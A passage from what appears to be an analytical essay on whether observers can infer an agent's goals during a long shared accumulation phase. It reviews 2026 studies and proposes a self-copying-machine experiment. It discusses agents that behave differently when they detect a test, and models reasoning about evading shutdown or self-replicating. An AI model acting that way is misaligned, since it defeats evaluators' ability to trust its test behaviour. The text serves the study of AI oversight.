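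Some pedestrians wrongly believed that certain places were closed, and the structured network often failed to detect this. Its F1 score for these beliefs was only 0.33, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. When the researchers specified that a pedestrian thought the true destination was closed, the network's predicted probability for that place fell by only about two percentage points halfway through the walk.

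### Shared stretches and habits

According to *WoRD*, vehicles on a roundabout follow the same arc for most of the way, and only the exit manoeuvre distinguishes those bound for different exits. The paper's method generates plausible complete paths to each exit, adjusts them to fit the observations so far, and converts the quality of the fit into a probability for each exit. The paper compares this method with a classifier, a network trained to predict the exit directly.

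In recordings from three real roundabouts, the classifier gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 92 percent in 48 percent of all moments, compared with 14 percent for the new method. Their ordinary accuracy differed much less, at 63 percent against 71. Because it had been trained to name the right exit, the classifier assigned high probabilities even when the evidence favoured no particular exit. An observer trained in the same way on completed industrial plans could be confidently wrong for most of the accumulation phase.

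These scores include the time after drivers had begun to turn off, so they can't show whether the shared arc itself contains a trace of the drivers' goals, such as a difference in lane or speed. To find out, the researchers would have to score the observers only up to the first exit.

An agent's habits can reveal its goal even when optimal planning would not. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) placed an agent at the left of a small grid, with goals at the top right and bottom right. Several routes to each goal were equally short, but the agent always went north and then east to the first goal, and east and then south to the second. Their observer learned the agent's habits from sample paths to each goal, then checked which set of habits best predicted the new actions. It had a perfect F1 score after seeing 20 to 40 percent of a path. An observer that had learned the best actions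 for each goal by trial and error, without seeing the agent's habits, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The task is easy because the habit differs between the goals from the first step. With no such habit and six goals, the four methods tested had F1 scores of 0.37 to 0.58 at a tenth of the path and 0.79 to 0.92 at three tenths. The observer also needs sample paths for every candidate goal. Nobody has these for a person with one plan for life, but an observer could produce them for a software agent by copying it and giving each copy a different goal.

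### Agents built from language models

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as lawful good or chaotic evil. The games produced more than 1.5 million behavioural sequences. Classifiers identified the motivation 98 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best recurrent network identified the belief system 24 percent of the time and a transformer 34 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

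The near-perfect result for motivations is weak evidence about agents that share an accumulation phase, because the four motivations call for different actions throughout the game. Each time a character finds an item, the designers score how well its choice suits its motivation. A character that seeks wealth gets 10 points for taking a heavy golden idol and none for leaving it, while the scores are reversed for a character that seeks speed. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character's choices earned at least 70 percent on this kind of scoring, so the classifiers rarely had to deal with ambiguous behaviour. The classifiers' input also included questions that the characters wrote, such as one about the value of a sceptre, and covered whole games rather than just openings.

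The belief systems are a better analogy for convergence, since several of them recommend the same act. A character might help a stranger out of duty, out of compassion or to keep good and evil in balance. Characters who do harm are easier to identify, and the transformer recognised chaotic evil 59 percent of the time but lawful neutral only 23 percent. Some of the failures may instead have occurred because the model didn't act on the beliefs it was given, in which case no observer could have recovered them from its actions. In one game, for example, a chaotic evil character reports a cruel prison warden to the authorities, and the scoring system rates this as strongly in character.

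The classifiers' accuracy also depended on which model played the characters. When Starace and Soule tested them on games played by three other language models, accuracy fell to 59–64 percent for motivations and 11–22 percent for belief systems.

An observer can also look inside a software agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move to a marked goal square in grids of various sizes. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text) and trained small networks, called probes, to extract information from them.

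An observer who saw only this agent's behaviour might have wrongly concluded that collecting keys was one of its goals. In a grid with a key that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67 percent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned an association from its training data, since players collect keys in many games.

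A probe of the model's activations could roughly locate the goal. It found the exact square 80 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 20 percent of the time on 15 by 15 grids, where its errors were usually a few squares. Another probe recovered part of the plan. Before the model started reasoning about its first move, this probe predicted the first four moves correctly in 13 percent of runs, compared with 0.4 percent by chance, but it could predict almost nothing beyond eight moves. Depending on grid size, between 42 and 74 percent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the first probe reconstructed, so in those cases the agent may well have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of the grid.

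The prompt included the goal's location, so the probe may only have recovered that information, and the experiment doesn't show that activations can reveal a goal the observer couldn't otherwise know. In principle, though, activations could be most useful during a long shared phase. Two planners' shadow prices become more alike as the time remaining increases, but a description of the goal in an agent's instructions or memory doesn't fade in this way.

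### The case against behavioural evidence

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that tests of behaviour cannot establish what an agent is disposed to do in general. An evaluator runs a finite set of tests and sees only the agent's responses. If two dispositions give every possible set of results the same probability, no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

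Such a θ′ is easy to construct if the agent receives a sign that a test is under way. θ′ acts as θ would whenever the sign is present and differently when it is absent. Santos-Grueiro calls the result normative indistinguishability. A model that has overfitted to the style of its tests can behave in the same way without intending to deceive anyone. The argument assumes that the evaluator can observe only behaviour and that the range of possible agents includes θ′.

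An exact turnpike gives the same result without any sign of a test, for as long as the shared phase lasts. In smooth problems the probabilities differ slightly, so the goals count as distinguishable under Santos-Grueiro's definition, even if no observer could measure precisely enough to tell them apart. The definition, like the theorems on recovering objectives, concerns what is possible in principle and doesn't account for how much evidence there is.

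The argument is weaker against an observer who watches the agent accumulate resources. An agent can behave well in a test without losing anything, but a planner that wants to keep half its oil and hides this by extracting faster uses up oil it can't replace. The argument also shows only that another disposition would fit the evidence, not how likely that disposition is, so an observer with good reason to think such agents are rare can still reach a conclusion.

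A different objection is that agents may not converge on accumulation. Philosophers disagree about this, and *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for evidence in the training of a language model. The study gave the same 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with publicly released training snapshots. A second language model judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning, for example about evading shutdown or self-replication.

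The share of such answers was 25.0 percent after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2 percent after training on preferences between answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The share reached 46.1 percent early in this stage and then fell to 11.8 percent by the end. If training towards an objective simply produced convergence, the share should have kept rising.

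Chance would not easily explain a fall this large, but the levels are uncertain. Another judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If later versions reasoned for longer, this limit may have cut off some of their answers before they reached a conclusion.

The tasks measure what a model writes in a single answer. They lack the conditions that produce a turnpike, which are stocks that grow through reinvestment and a distant final date. A model that never writes about seizing resources might still reinvest for years if asked to run a growing factory.

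### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives agents different terminal goals and a long shared accumulation phase, then scores an observer before the agents' behaviour diverges. The self-copying machines from the earlier example would suit such a test. Each agent would start with ten machines and have 20 simulated years to make as many bicycles or as many shoes as possible, depending on its goal. A machine could build copies of itself at a rate of 0.5 a year or make either product. The observer would see how the agent assigns its machines, but not its instructions or anything it writes, and would have to name the goal after ten years.

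With constant returns, the best plan is to build only machines until two years before the end, so an observer of optimal agents should do no better than chance at guessing the goal before then. If an observer of other agents does better, their habits or mistakes, or a flaw in the experiment, must be revealing the goal.

In a second version, the output of bicycles or shoes is proportional to the square root of the number of machines making them. Optimal agents then leave a trace whose size the experimenter knows in advance.

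| Years to go | Machines in total | Machines making the final product |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 122 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1,470 | 14 |
| 5 | 16,100 | 2,020 |
| 2 | 40,500 | 40,500 |

If agents must assign whole machines, an observer would see almost nothing for the first seven years. After ten years, about 14 of the 1,470 machines make bicycles or shoes, which an observer with accurate records would notice immediately. But an agent that built only machines for those ten years would end up with just half a percent fewer bicycles, so real agents may leave no trace of their goals. Repeating the experiment with a 30-year plan and ending the observation after 20 years would test whether only the time remaining matters. In theory, about 1 percent of the machines should again be making the final product at that point.

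A third version would check that the agents plan well enough, and the observers are skilled enough, for a failure to recognise goals early to be informative. Machines can be built with either rubber or aluminium, both in fixed supply. Shoes need rubber and bicycles need aluminium, so a planner who wants shoes should save rubber from the first day by building machines with aluminium, and a competent observer should notice this early.

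The experimenter should run all three versions with a program that computes the best plan, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and language-model agents. Some language-model agents should get meaningless names for the two products, in case associations with shoes or bicycles affect their behaviour as keys did in the grid world. One observer could compare each record with the computed plans, and another could learn from labelled runs by the same kind of agent. With two equally common goals, about 800 test runs would give an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an observer who is right 55 percent of the time from one who guesses. The experimenter has to count whole runs rather than decisions, because the decisions within a run depend on one another.

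A probe could examine the activations of the same agents over the same ten years. It would succeed trivially if the goal were written in the agent's instructions, so a fairer test would use agents that had acquired their goals through training and all had identical instructions.
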